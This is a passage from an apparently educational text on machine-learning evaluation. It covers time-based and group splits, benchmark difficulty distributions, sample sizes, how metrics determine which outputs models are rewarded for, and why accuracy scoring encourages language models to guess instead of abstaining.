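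The ranking of the models changed with the split. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, lost some of its advantage over neural networks on time-based tests in six of the eight datasets. With a random split, TabR, which looks up similar training examples before predicting, beat a plain neural network on restaurant cooking times and insurance sales. On the time-based tests in the benchmark's main comparison, TabR did slightly worse than the plain network, with a larger error on cooking times (0.4828 against 0.4820) and a lower AUC on insurance (0.9487 against 0.9500). AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Both gaps are tiny, and the second may be noise. The researchers suggest that old examples are less useful for look-up once the data have drifted.

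TabR's trouble also came partly from how the earlier data were divided between training and validation. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) kept the later test data and changed only this division. Rubachev and colleagues had used the most recent of the earlier data for validation. Dividing the data randomly instead produced models that did better on the later test, probably because they could train on examples closer in time to it. Look-up methods gained most. The random division also gave less stable results, so Cai and Ye designed an improved time-ordered one that performs about as well. The validation set therefore doesn't have to be drawn in the same way as the test set, which still has to imitate deployment.

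The toxicity study found a larger reversal. Suárez-Barro and colleagues ran about 20 models on nine datasets of molecules. Two of the best were KPGT, which learns from both molecular structure and standard chemical descriptors, and GeoDILI, which uses the angles between bonds. The scores below are Matthews correlations multiplied by 100, so 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Split | What is new in the test | KPGT | GeoDILI |
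|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual molecules | 47.5 | 40.1 |
| Scaffold | Core structures | 41.6 | 38.6 |
| Greatest dissimilarity | Molecules as unlike the others as possible | 41.2 | 34.2 |
| Time-based | Later molecules | 34.3 | 37.4 |

A single dataset, ClinTox, puts GeoDILI ahead of KPGT in the last row. A chemist screening next year's compounds would therefore pick KPGT from the first three rows but GeoDILI from the last. ClinTox compares approved drugs with drugs that failed in clinical trials because they were toxic, and it contains very few toxic ones. On its time-based test, KPGT scored −1.2 and GeoDILI 31.3. Without ClinTox, KPGT is ahead by 38.8 to 38.1, and even with it the two models' confidence intervals overlap. The study is good evidence that KPGT's seven-point lead disappears on later molecules, but weak evidence that GeoDILI is better.

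*MalariaNet* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a random split can also lead developers to keep parts of a model that don't measurably improve its accuracy. The standard benchmark for detecting malaria in images has 27,558 blood cells from about 200 slides, and cells on the same slide share their staining, lighting and focus. When cells were split at random, the paper's network of 21,000 parameters scored 97.06%, just ahead of the 96.90% of MobileNetV2, which is about 100 times larger. When whole slides were kept apart, the small network scored 95.61% and MobileNetV2 96.51%. The small network's score varied by about a point between runs, so this reversal isn't conclusive either, but all eight networks in the study scored lower on the slide split. In four comparisons on the random split, parts of the small network's design had appeared to add 0.37 to 0.78 points. On the slide split,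 the same comparisons gave differences between −0.08 and 0.24 points, well within the noise.

Stricter splits don't always change how models rank. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) compares methods for choosing promising compounds from an HIV dataset. Splitting by scaffold lowered the AUC of its baseline model from 0.854 to 0.832, but the ranking of the methods barely changed (rank correlation 0.964). An evaluator who is unsure whether a stricter split would change the ranking can run both splits and check whether the same model comes first.

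### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

Even a test set without leakage can contain the wrong proportions of easy and hard questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place every question on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest) and treat a benchmark as a distribution along that scale. They then use the Wasserstein distance, W₁, to measure how far this distribution is from a target, such as the mix of difficulties expected in use. W₁ is the smallest average shift in difficulty needed to turn the benchmark's distribution into the target.

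Let Δ(z) be one model's lead over another on questions of difficulty z, D_B its average lead on the benchmark, and D_μ its average lead on the target. Suppose that Δ never changes faster than a rate L as difficulty changes. Then

|D_B − D_μ| ≤ L · W₁

Moving a question by a distance d changes the lead on it by at most L·d, so moving the whole benchmark onto the target changes the average lead by at most L·W₁. If a model's lead on the target is larger than this, the same model must also lead on the benchmark. By the same argument, a model that leads by more than L·W₁ on the benchmark must also lead on the target. This second result is more useful in practice because the evaluator can observe the lead on the benchmark.

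For example, suppose easy questions have difficulty 0.2 and hard ones 0.8. Model C gets 92% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, and model D gets 88% and 62%. In use, half of the questions will be hard.

| Share of hard questions | W₁ to the target | Model C | Model D | D's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (target) | 0 | 71.0% | 75.0% | 4.0 points |
| 40% | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 75.2% | 77.6% | 2.4 points |
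| 20% | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 83.6% | 82.8% | −0.8 points |

D's lead rises from −4 to 12 points over a distance of 0.6, so L is 0.16 / 0.6, or about 0.27. For the benchmark with 40% hard questions, L·W₁ is 1.6 points, which is less than D's true lead of 4, so the ranking can't reverse. For the benchmark with 20%, L·W₁ is 4.8 points, so the ranking can reverse, and here it does.

The result relies on the strong assumption that a model's expected score depends only on difficulty, so that a hard question in the benchmark can stand for any equally hard question in use. This assumption fails if the benchmark's hard questions are about geometry and the users' are about tax law. The evaluator also needs a value for L, which can be large if one model suddenly starts to fail beyond a certain difficulty. The formula covers expected scores, so for measured scores Sun and colleagues add a term for random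 error, which shrinks as the evaluator adds questions or attempts.

They applied the distance to 25 benchmarks, estimating each question's difficulty from which models could solve it. Since they had no deployment data, they used an even spread of difficulty as the target, and 10 of the 25 benchmarks were at a distance of 0.10 or more from it. At a distance of 0.10, a three-point lead is safe only if L is below 0.3. The even spread is a neutral default, which an evaluator with a deployment statement should replace. They also looked for ranges of difficulty that a benchmark doesn't test. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has no problems in one stretch covering 16.5% of the difficulty scale, so it could miss an improvement confined to that stretch, however many times a developer ran it.

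### The fixed questions and the wider population

Even after an evaluator has chosen which population the questions should represent, chance still affects the measured accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST report AI 800-3) shows how to estimate both benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions. Both estimates are uncertain because a language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The estimate of generalized accuracy has a second source of uncertainty, because it also depends on which questions were drawn.

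Suppose a model always answers 60% of questions correctly and has an even chance on the other 40%, for an accuracy of 80%. The variance within questions is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The variance between questions is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. With n questions and k attempts at each, the standard errors are √(0.10 / nk) for benchmark accuracy and √((0.06 + 0.10 / k) / n) for generalized accuracy. For 400 questions, the 95% margins are:

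| Attempts per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±3.9 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 | ±2.6 |
| 100 | ±0.3 | ±2.4 |

A hundred attempts nearly eliminate the uncertainty about how the model does on these 400 questions, but the evaluator needs more questions to learn how it would have done on another 400.

Keller and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave narrower valid intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions. The approach can also help an evaluator decide whether to spend money on more questions or more attempts at each question. NIST describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%.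 On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more from question to question. When they judged whether arguments were logically valid, the opposite was true. Extra attempts would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, while the table task would benefit more from extra questions.

### How many questions separate two models

Suppose one model's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 83%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of questions is approximately

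n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / 0.03²

where V is the variance of the difference in scores for one question. If each model answers its own set of questions, V is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.301. If both answer the same questions, V is usually smaller because they tend to fail on the same ones. It then equals the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, minus 0.03².

| Design, with one attempt per question | V | Questions needed |
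|---|---|---|
| Separate questions for each model | 0.301 | 2,600 per model |
| Same questions; exactly one model is right on 15% | 0.149 | 1,300 |
| Same questions; exactly one model is right on 9% | 0.089 | 780 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) generally recommends paired comparison because it increases precision with no drawback. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests that benchmark creators use this kind of formula to decide how many questions to commission. Many existing tests are too small to reliably detect a three-point difference. GPQA-Diamond, a popular set of science questions, has only 198. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the questions, GPQA-Diamond can reliably detect a gap of about 7.6 points, and the supplier's 500 messages can detect a gap of about 4.8.

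These figures hold only if the questions are independent, and examples from one group usually aren't. In the malaria study, treating every cell as independent gave a 95% margin of ±0.6 points. When the researchers resampled whole slides instead, the margin grew to ±1.2 points on two of their test splits and ±3.3 on the third. Language-model evaluations have the same problem when several questions share a passage or paraphrase one another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

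A common correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of examples per group and ρ is their correlation within a group. If the supplier's 500 messages come from 100 customers who wrote five each, and ρ is 0.3, the factor is 2.2. The test is then only as precise as one with about 227 independent messages, and can detect a gap of about 7 points between two models. To detect a three-point gap, the supplier would need nearly 2,900 messages at five per customer, or about 1,300 if it took only one from each customer.

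## Choosing a metric by the behaviour it rewards

Once an evaluator has a test set, they still have to decide how to score the answers. A model can often turn the same knowledge into several different answers, and the metric determines which of them a developer will want. An evaluator can work this out in advance by finding the output with the best expected score:

â = the output a that maximises E[ m(a, Y) ]

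Here m is the metric, and the average runs over every answer Y that might be right, weighted by the probability the model gives it. If the metric measures error, the best output minimises the average instead. Statisticians call this output the Bayes rule.

### A forecast of rain

Suppose a weather model gives a 70% probability of no rain tomorrow and a 30% probability of 10 mm, but has to issue a single number, a. Its expected squared error is

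0.7 · a² + 0.3 · (10 − a)² = 21 + (a − 3)²

which is lowest at 3 mm, an amount that never falls. Its expected absolute error is 0.7 · a + 0.3 · (10 − a) = 3 + 0.4 · a for any forecast from 0 to 10 mm, which is lowest at 0.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 30 | 3.0 |
| 3 mm | 21 | 4.2 |
| 10 mm | 70 | 7.0 |

The same reasoning works for any distribution. Expected squared error equals the variance of Y plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean, so the mean is always the best forecast. For absolute error, raising the forecast slightly increases the error if the outcome is below the forecast and reduces it if the outcome is above. Raising it therefore lowers the expected error until half the probability lies on each side, at the median.

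Whether 3 mm is a good forecast depends on the user. It suits a reservoir manager who adds up a year of forecasts, but not somebody deciding whether to hold a wedding outdoors. Other common metrics reward other outputs:

| Metric | Output with the best expected score | In the rain example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The mean | 3 mm |
| Absolute error | The median | 0 mm |
| Accuracy | The most likely class | "Dry" |
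| Log score or Brier score | The true probabilities | 30% chance of rain |
| AUC (also called AUROC) | Any numbers in the same order as the probabilities | Any number, if likelier days get higher ones |
| F1 | "Yes" above half the best attainable F1 | "Rain" if the best attainable F1 is below 0.6 |

### Forecasts that don't match the metric

A good forecaster can score worse than a bad one if the metric rewards a different output from the one the good forecaster issues. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and always forecast the true mean. An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the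 pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97. Using the statistician's knowledge to forecast the median instead reduced the absolute error to 0.86.

Absolute percentage error did worse still, favouring the pessimist by a factor of about 18. It divides each error by the actual value, so forecasting too high on a day with a tiny value produces a very large error, and the best strategy in this simulation was to forecast barely more than zero. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting cites, 44% to 52% of respondents used this metric.

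Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner demonstration in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, using forecasts that all contain the same information. They simulated 10,000 weather outcomes and issued the mean, the median and the 90% quantile (the value that the outcome stays below nine times in ten) as forecasts. Quantile loss at the 90% level penalises a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

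| Forecast issued | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | 90% quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | **7.58** | 5.09 | 2.58 |
| Median | 7.75 | **5.00** | 3.08 |
| 90% quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | **1.43** |

Each forecast wins on its own metric, although none of the three forecasters has more information than the others. An evaluator should therefore tell developers in advance either which metric it will use or which quantity to forecast. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) shows how a mismatch between the two can change the winner. When it scored the means of five forecasters' distributions by absolute error, one forecaster beat another, with an error of 0.706 against 0.729. When it scored their medians instead, the first forecaster lost, with 0.754 against 0.686. Squared error on the means also favoured the second forecaster.

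Weighting errors also changes the best forecast. Suppose an evaluator thinks rainy days matter more and counts their squared errors three times. If w is the weight, the best forecast is then E[wY] / E[w] = 9 / 1.6 ≈ 5.6 mm. The evaluator wanted more care on rainy days but will also get exaggerated forecasts of rain, because the weight depends on an outcome that the forecaster doesn't yet know.

### Scores for probabilities

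Accuracy gives one point for the right class and none for a wrong one, so the expected score of any class is its probability and the best choice is the likeliest class. It rewards "dry" equally whether the chance of rain is 1% or 49%. (It also rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, which the next section covers.)

To learn the probability itself, an evaluator needs a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting anything other than their true belief, and strictly proper if every other report lowers it. Let p be the true probability of rain and q the reported one. The Brier score is the squared difference between q and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for dry. Its expected value is

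p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q² = p · (1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest at q = p. The log score penalises a forecast by −log q if it rains and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so again q = p.

The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) list a third metric beside the other two, the absolute difference between q and the outcome. The expected value of this difference is p + q · (1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so the best report is always 0 or 1, and a forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain should report 0% under this metric.

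Proper scoring rules differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence. If the true chance is 30%, forecasting 1% instead of 30% raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.29, but more than doubles the expected log penalty, from 0.61 to 1.39. A forecast of 0% for something that happens gets an infinite log penalty. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that the forecasting site GJOpen uses the Brier score and its competitor Metaculus uses the log score.

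Evaluators can lose this property by accident. They often convert a score into a "skill score", which expresses the improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the original score is proper, though for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible with many independent forecasts.

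### Rankings and F1

AUC compares cases in pairs. If two independent cases have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being positive, the chance that only the first is positive is p₁ · (1 − p₂), and the chance that only the second is positive is p₂ · (1 − p₁). The first product is larger exactly when p₁ > p₂, so the best ranking orders cases by their probability of being positive. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so predicted risks of 90%, 80% and 70% for three patients get the same AUC as 9%, 8% and 7%.

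F1 combines precision, the share of the model's alarms that are right, with recall, the share of positive cases it catches. Evaluators often use it when positive cases are rare. With tp for true positives, fp for false alarms and fn for missed cases,

F1 = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn)

F1 is twice the number of correct alarms divided by the number of actual positives plus the number of alarms. One more alarm, on a case with probability s of being positive, therefore adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2s to the numerator. This raises the ratio if 2s exceeds the current F1, so the model should give an alarm whenever s exceeds half the best attainable F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this for models whose probabilities are accurate.

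The threshold depends on how well the model does on the whole batch, so the right label for one case depends on the others. If all the other cases have a 50% probability of being positive, labelling them all positive gives an F1 of about 2/3, and a case needs a probability above 1/3 to be labelled positive. In a batch of harder cases, a probability of 10% could be enough.

A model that cannot tell positive examples from negative ones gets its best F1 by labelling everything positive. Lipton and colleagues examined this problem in a system that tags medical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If the evaluator averages F1 across labels, and the system has lost the information needed to recognise rare labels, it scores best by attaching those labels to articles very often, which librarians would not want.

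### Setting a threshold from costs

An evaluator who knows what errors cost can choose a threshold directly. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the rule: choose the class with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that missing a case of a rare disease does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm for a patient with probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p, and no alarm has an expected cost of 19p. The alarm is better when

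p > 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%

Accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, so maximising it means raising an alarm only when the chance of disease exceeds 50%. Suppose a missed case does 19 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, and 1,000 patients each have a 10% chance of the disease. A model that never raises an alarm classifies 900 patients correctly but misses 100 cases, which does 1,900 units of harm. One that raises an alarm for everyone classifies only 100 correctly but does 900 units of harm. A developer who maximises accuracy will choose the first model, although it does more than twice as much harm.

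Maximising F1 would give the 5% threshold only if the best attainable F1 were 0.1. A better model has a higher F1 threshold, whereas the threshold from costs changes only if the costs change.

It is usually best to train and compare models with a proper scoring rule, then set the threshold separately, according to how bad each kind of error is. If that changes, the developer can move the threshold without retraining. The energy supplier's 50% threshold for urgent messages is right only if leaving an urgent message waiting is as bad as reading a routine one early. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold should be 10%.

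### Weather models that smoothed away storms

The problem in the rain example also occurs in real AI weather forecasting. The first generation of models, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, were trained to minimise mean squared error. If a model forecasts a storm of the right strength 200 km from its true position, squared error penalises it twice, once for the storm that isn't there and once for the one it missed. A forecast of a weak, blurred storm over the whole area scores better.

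Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive how much blurring pays. Suppose the real weather varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the weather. The expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest at σ = ρ. If small weather systems are predictable with a correlation of only 0.6, a forecast with realistic variation has an error of 0.8. Shrinking the variation to 0.6 reduces the error to 0.64, a gain of 20% without any new information about the weather.

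GraphCast forecasts on a grid with points about 28 km apart, but Subich and colleagues found that its five-day forecasts were already missing a quarter of the natural energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km. They changed the loss to penalise wrong amounts of variation separately from wrong positions, then continued training the existing model for about 26 GPU-days, compared with about a GPU-year to train a comparable model from scratch. The change improved the effective resolution to about 160 km, although the two figures use different criteria, because the new model's limit is where it starts to produce too much variation rather than too little. Five days ahead, both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak. Over the summer of 2022, the new version predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better and their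 positions equally well.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) went further and changed the kind of output. Its AIFS Single model, which issues one forecast and trains on squared error, entered operation in February 2025. For a second model, ECMWF used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper score for a whole distribution:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ · E|X − X′|

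X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, and y is what happened. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second rewards forecasts that differ from one another. In the rain example, a set of forecasts that are all 3 mm has an expected CRPS of 4.2, and a set that are all 0 has 3.0. A set with 30% of forecasts at 10 mm and the rest at 0 has 2.1, the best possible, so no individual forecast has to be an unrealistic compromise.

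ECMWF also had to adapt the score for small sets of forecasts. A standard correction, the "fair" CRPS, does not penalise one forecast, however wrong, if all the others match the outcome exactly. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) explain in *AIFS-CRPS* that the low-precision arithmetic used in training makes such cases more likely, so they mixed 95% of the fair score with 5% of the ordinary one.

Their model showed no visible blurring even ten days ahead. For most upper-air variables, it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5–20%. It did worse at heights where the pressure is 100 hPa or less, probably because of another choice in the loss. The higher-resolution version weighted errors in proportion to air pressure, so an error at 850 hPa, near the ground, counted 8.5 times as much as one at 100 hPa.

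ECMWF put this ensemble into operation on 1 July 2025, with 51 forecasts per run. NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have also adopted CRPS training, according to *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025).

CRPS also has a weakness when developers apply it to each place separately, because it then doesn't measure whether a forecast captures how weather in different places is related. Suppose two neighbouring towns always get rain together, with a 30% chance. A set of forecasts that gives each town a 30% chance of rain independently has the same expected score as one that gives them rain together, but it would badly mislead anyone planning for floods across the region. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) identifies this weakness and adds that models trained this way tend to have too little fine detail. However, in *Skillful joint probabilistic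 weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained Google DeepMind's FGN model only on scores for single locations, and it still captured how weather in different places is related, apparently because of constraints built into the network.

ECMWF replaced its ensemble on 12 May 2026 with a second version, trained on a loss that also compares forecasts and outcomes at several spatial scales. According to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, this improves the representation of weather at those scales. *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting* (2026) extends training with a score by adding tasks in which the model has to recover the future weather from a noisy version of it.

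Gneiting and colleagues tested whether AI models only appeared to beat physics-based ones because both were scored on squared error, which the AI models were trained to minimise. They converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method and compared the results by CRPS. GraphCast still beat ECMWF's leading physics-based model, so its lead was real, although its forecasts were also blurred.

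### Docking models that broke the molecules

Docking models predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits in a protein. Researchers usually count a prediction as a success if its atoms are on average within 2 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). As in the rain example, training a model to minimise expected squared distance rewards it for averaging the possibilities. If a molecule is equally likely to sit either way round, the model does best by placing each atom halfway between its two possible positions, which can squash the molecule flat.

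DiffDock, a 2022 model by Corso, Stärk and colleagues, avoids this by generating several distinct poses and ranking them. It succeeded on 38% of a standard test, against 23% for traditional docking software and 20% for earlier deep-learning models. But when success is measured by distance alone, a pose with impossible bond lengths, or with atoms that overlap the protein, still passes if it is close enough to the true pose.

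Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023) wrote *PoseBusters*, a program that checks for such faults. On 308 recent protein structures, DiffDock placed 38% of molecules within 2 ångströms, but only 12% were both close and physically valid. For AutoDock Vina, a traditional program with physical terms in its scoring, the figures were 60% and 58%. Adding the validity checks therefore widened DiffDock's deficit from 22 to 46 percentage points.

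Developers then began to build the checks into their designs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 (2024) generates several candidate structures and ranks them with a formula that penalises clashing atoms. For the PoseBusters test, its developers also penalised candidates that were mirror images of the right molecule, but 4.4% of the final predictions still had this fault. Boltz-1x, a 2025 version of an open model with a similar design, uses physical constraints to steer each structure while generating it. These methods make the output more plausible, but they don't show that the model has learned the physics. A developer who optimises for a list of checks may also miss faults that aren't on it.

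### Translations tuned to a metric

For many years, researchers scored machine translation mainly with BLEU, which counts the words and short phrases that a translation shares with a human reference. The best output under BLEU is the one that shares the most phrases, on average, with the references a translator might have written, so it may not be a good sentence.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Wu, Schuster and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune an English–French system to a variant of BLEU. Its BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but its score from human raters went from 4.46 to 4.44 on a scale from 0 to 6. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes worse results in other work from this period, in which models trained on word-overlap metrics learned to write text that scored well but wasn't fluent. Researchers responded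 by mixing the metric with the ordinary training objective, and later by using metrics that compare meaning.

A better metric can make this kind of optimisation useful. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, applied this section's method almost literally by sampling many translations from a model, treating them as possible references, and choosing the one with the highest expected score. When the metric was BLEURT, which is trained on human ratings, human raters judged the chosen translations significantly better than the usual output, even though their BLEU scores were lower.

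Newer metrics still disagree with people often enough that a developer who optimises for them will sometimes be optimising for their errors. Gehrmann tested CometKiwi, a metric from 2022, on pairs of translations that human raters had scored similarly. It picked the translation they preferred in 86% of pairs from English to Chinese and 68% from English to German, but in only 59% from either language into English, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4o, a much larger language model, did better into English (71% and 77%) but worse into German (61%) and Chinese (80%). In 2025, the organisers of WMT, the field's main annual competition, warned that their preliminary automatic ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among translations, and they made the human ranking the official one.

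### Gene weights that changed the winner

The choice of metric can also determine which type of model researchers consider worth building. In *The Metric Picks the Winner*, Bisht and Agarwal (2026) compared six ways of predicting how human immune cells respond to a drug. Their data came from a public prediction contest and covered 14,026 compounds and the activity of 12,995 genes. They split the compounds by scaffold.

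Both their metrics were weighted squared errors, and only the weights differed. At first they didn't have the contest's weights, so they weighted each gene by the inverse of its variance, which gives the least weight to the genes that change most. The contest's own metric instead gives the most weight to the genes that each compound actually moved. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Inverse-variance weights (rank) | Contest weights (rank) |
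|---|---|---|
| Neural network using chemistry alone | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Neural network with added information about similar compounds | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average response to similar compounds | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear model on chemical descriptors | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear model on structural fingerprints | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
| Average response to all training compounds | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

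With the first set of weights, the researchers concluded that a simple linear model was best and that neural networks were pointless, a common finding in this field. With the contest's weights, that linear model fell to fifth and both neural networks beat it. The rank correlation between the two metrics is 0.2, so the rankings are closer to unrelated than to opposite, and Bisht and Agarwal slightly overstate the difference when they say the metrics rank the models almost in reverse. The change at the top is still well supported, since the second-placed network beat the fingerprint model by 0.012 across 5,611 compounds (95% interval 0.010 to 0.014).

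A typical drug leaves most genes nearly unchanged, so a model that predicts something close to the average response is nearly right about them. The inverse-variance weights reward it for this, while the contest's weights penalise it for missing the few genes that matter.

However, those weights probably favour models that exaggerate responses, because they depend on the outcome, like the triple weight on rainy days. A chemist looking for a drug's main effects may accept that, but one checking for side effects might get too many false leads. The study used one type of cell and tested the neural networks on only two of the five divisions of the data, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

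### Reporting several metrics

Reporting several metrics at once helps, because a developer can't easily hide a fault that another metric measures. Meteorologists can detect blurred forecasts by comparing their variation with that of the real atmosphere, and PoseBusters exposed DiffDock's broken molecules without any change to the distance score. Reporting both sets of gene weights would also have warned readers that the best model depended on the choice of weights.

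But a single output can't be optimal under every metric. In the rain example, 3 mm is the best forecast under squared error and 0 mm is the best under absolute error, and the forecaster has to issue one of them. Training also usually optimises a single number. If that number is a weighted sum of several metrics, the weights determine the trade-off between them. Developers choosing a model to release and leaderboards ranking models also need one metric, or a rule for combining several, when different models score best on different metrics. Adding up results from different tasks raises the same problem, which a later section covers.

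People can overrule the deciding metric. Clare and colleagues report that the 2026 version of AIFS Single has less smoothing and more realistic tropical air circulation, but that these improvements did not translate directly into better verification scores. ECMWF still released it, though a developer who kept only changes that raised the score might have discarded these improvements.

An evaluator can sometimes avoid part of the conflict by asking for probabilities instead of a single answer. If a model forecasts a 70% chance of no rain and a 30% chance of 10 mm, one user can calculate the mean, another can calculate the median, and a third can decide whether to cancel an outdoor event. The evaluator can then compare models using a proper scoring rule, without favouring any of these users' point forecasts. This is harder for translations and molecules because nobody can list every possible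 answer. In those cases, the evaluator has to name the deciding metric before testing starts, work out what output it rewards, and use the other metrics to look for the faults that output is likely to have.

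## Scoring wrong answers and "I don't know"

Accuracy gives "I don't know" and a wrong answer the same score, zero. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that this helps explain why language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. They propose that evaluators deduct points for wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

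Suppose a model's likeliest answer has a probability p of being right. Its expected scores under accuracy are:

answer: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

abstain: 0

If one of a finite list of plausible answers is right, the most likely one has a probability above zero, so giving that answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a blind guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores better on average than "I don't know."

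How a metric scores wrong answers and "I don't know" can change which of two models ranks first. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

### Error penalties and thresholds

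Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, while a right one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) · L, which is above zero when

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

This is the cost rule from the previous section applied to abstention, and it goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. For a model that is 30% sure of its answer:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
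|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |

Suppose a right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with a 30% chance of being right should stop answering once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43 points. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess scores zero on average if the penalty is 1/3 of a point.

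An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, just as it should with a 3-point penalty for errors.

Examiners have long used such penalties, but evaluators of language models have usually applied them without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear how errors and abstentions will be scored. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

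### Errors from pretraining

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, can cause hallucination as well as scoring. Kalai and colleagues prove that it produces errors even if every statement in the training data is true. Any language model can serve as a classifier that labels a statement valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, apart from correction terms that are often small.

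For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the classifier can't do better than chance on people who are missing from the training data. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the data is a good estimate of how often a question will involve a fact that isn't there. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a capital city wrong, because capitals appear many times.

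A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be poor at predicting text, since real documents state birthdays. Later training can teach a model to abstain, but it doesn't always succeed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

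### What popular evaluations reward

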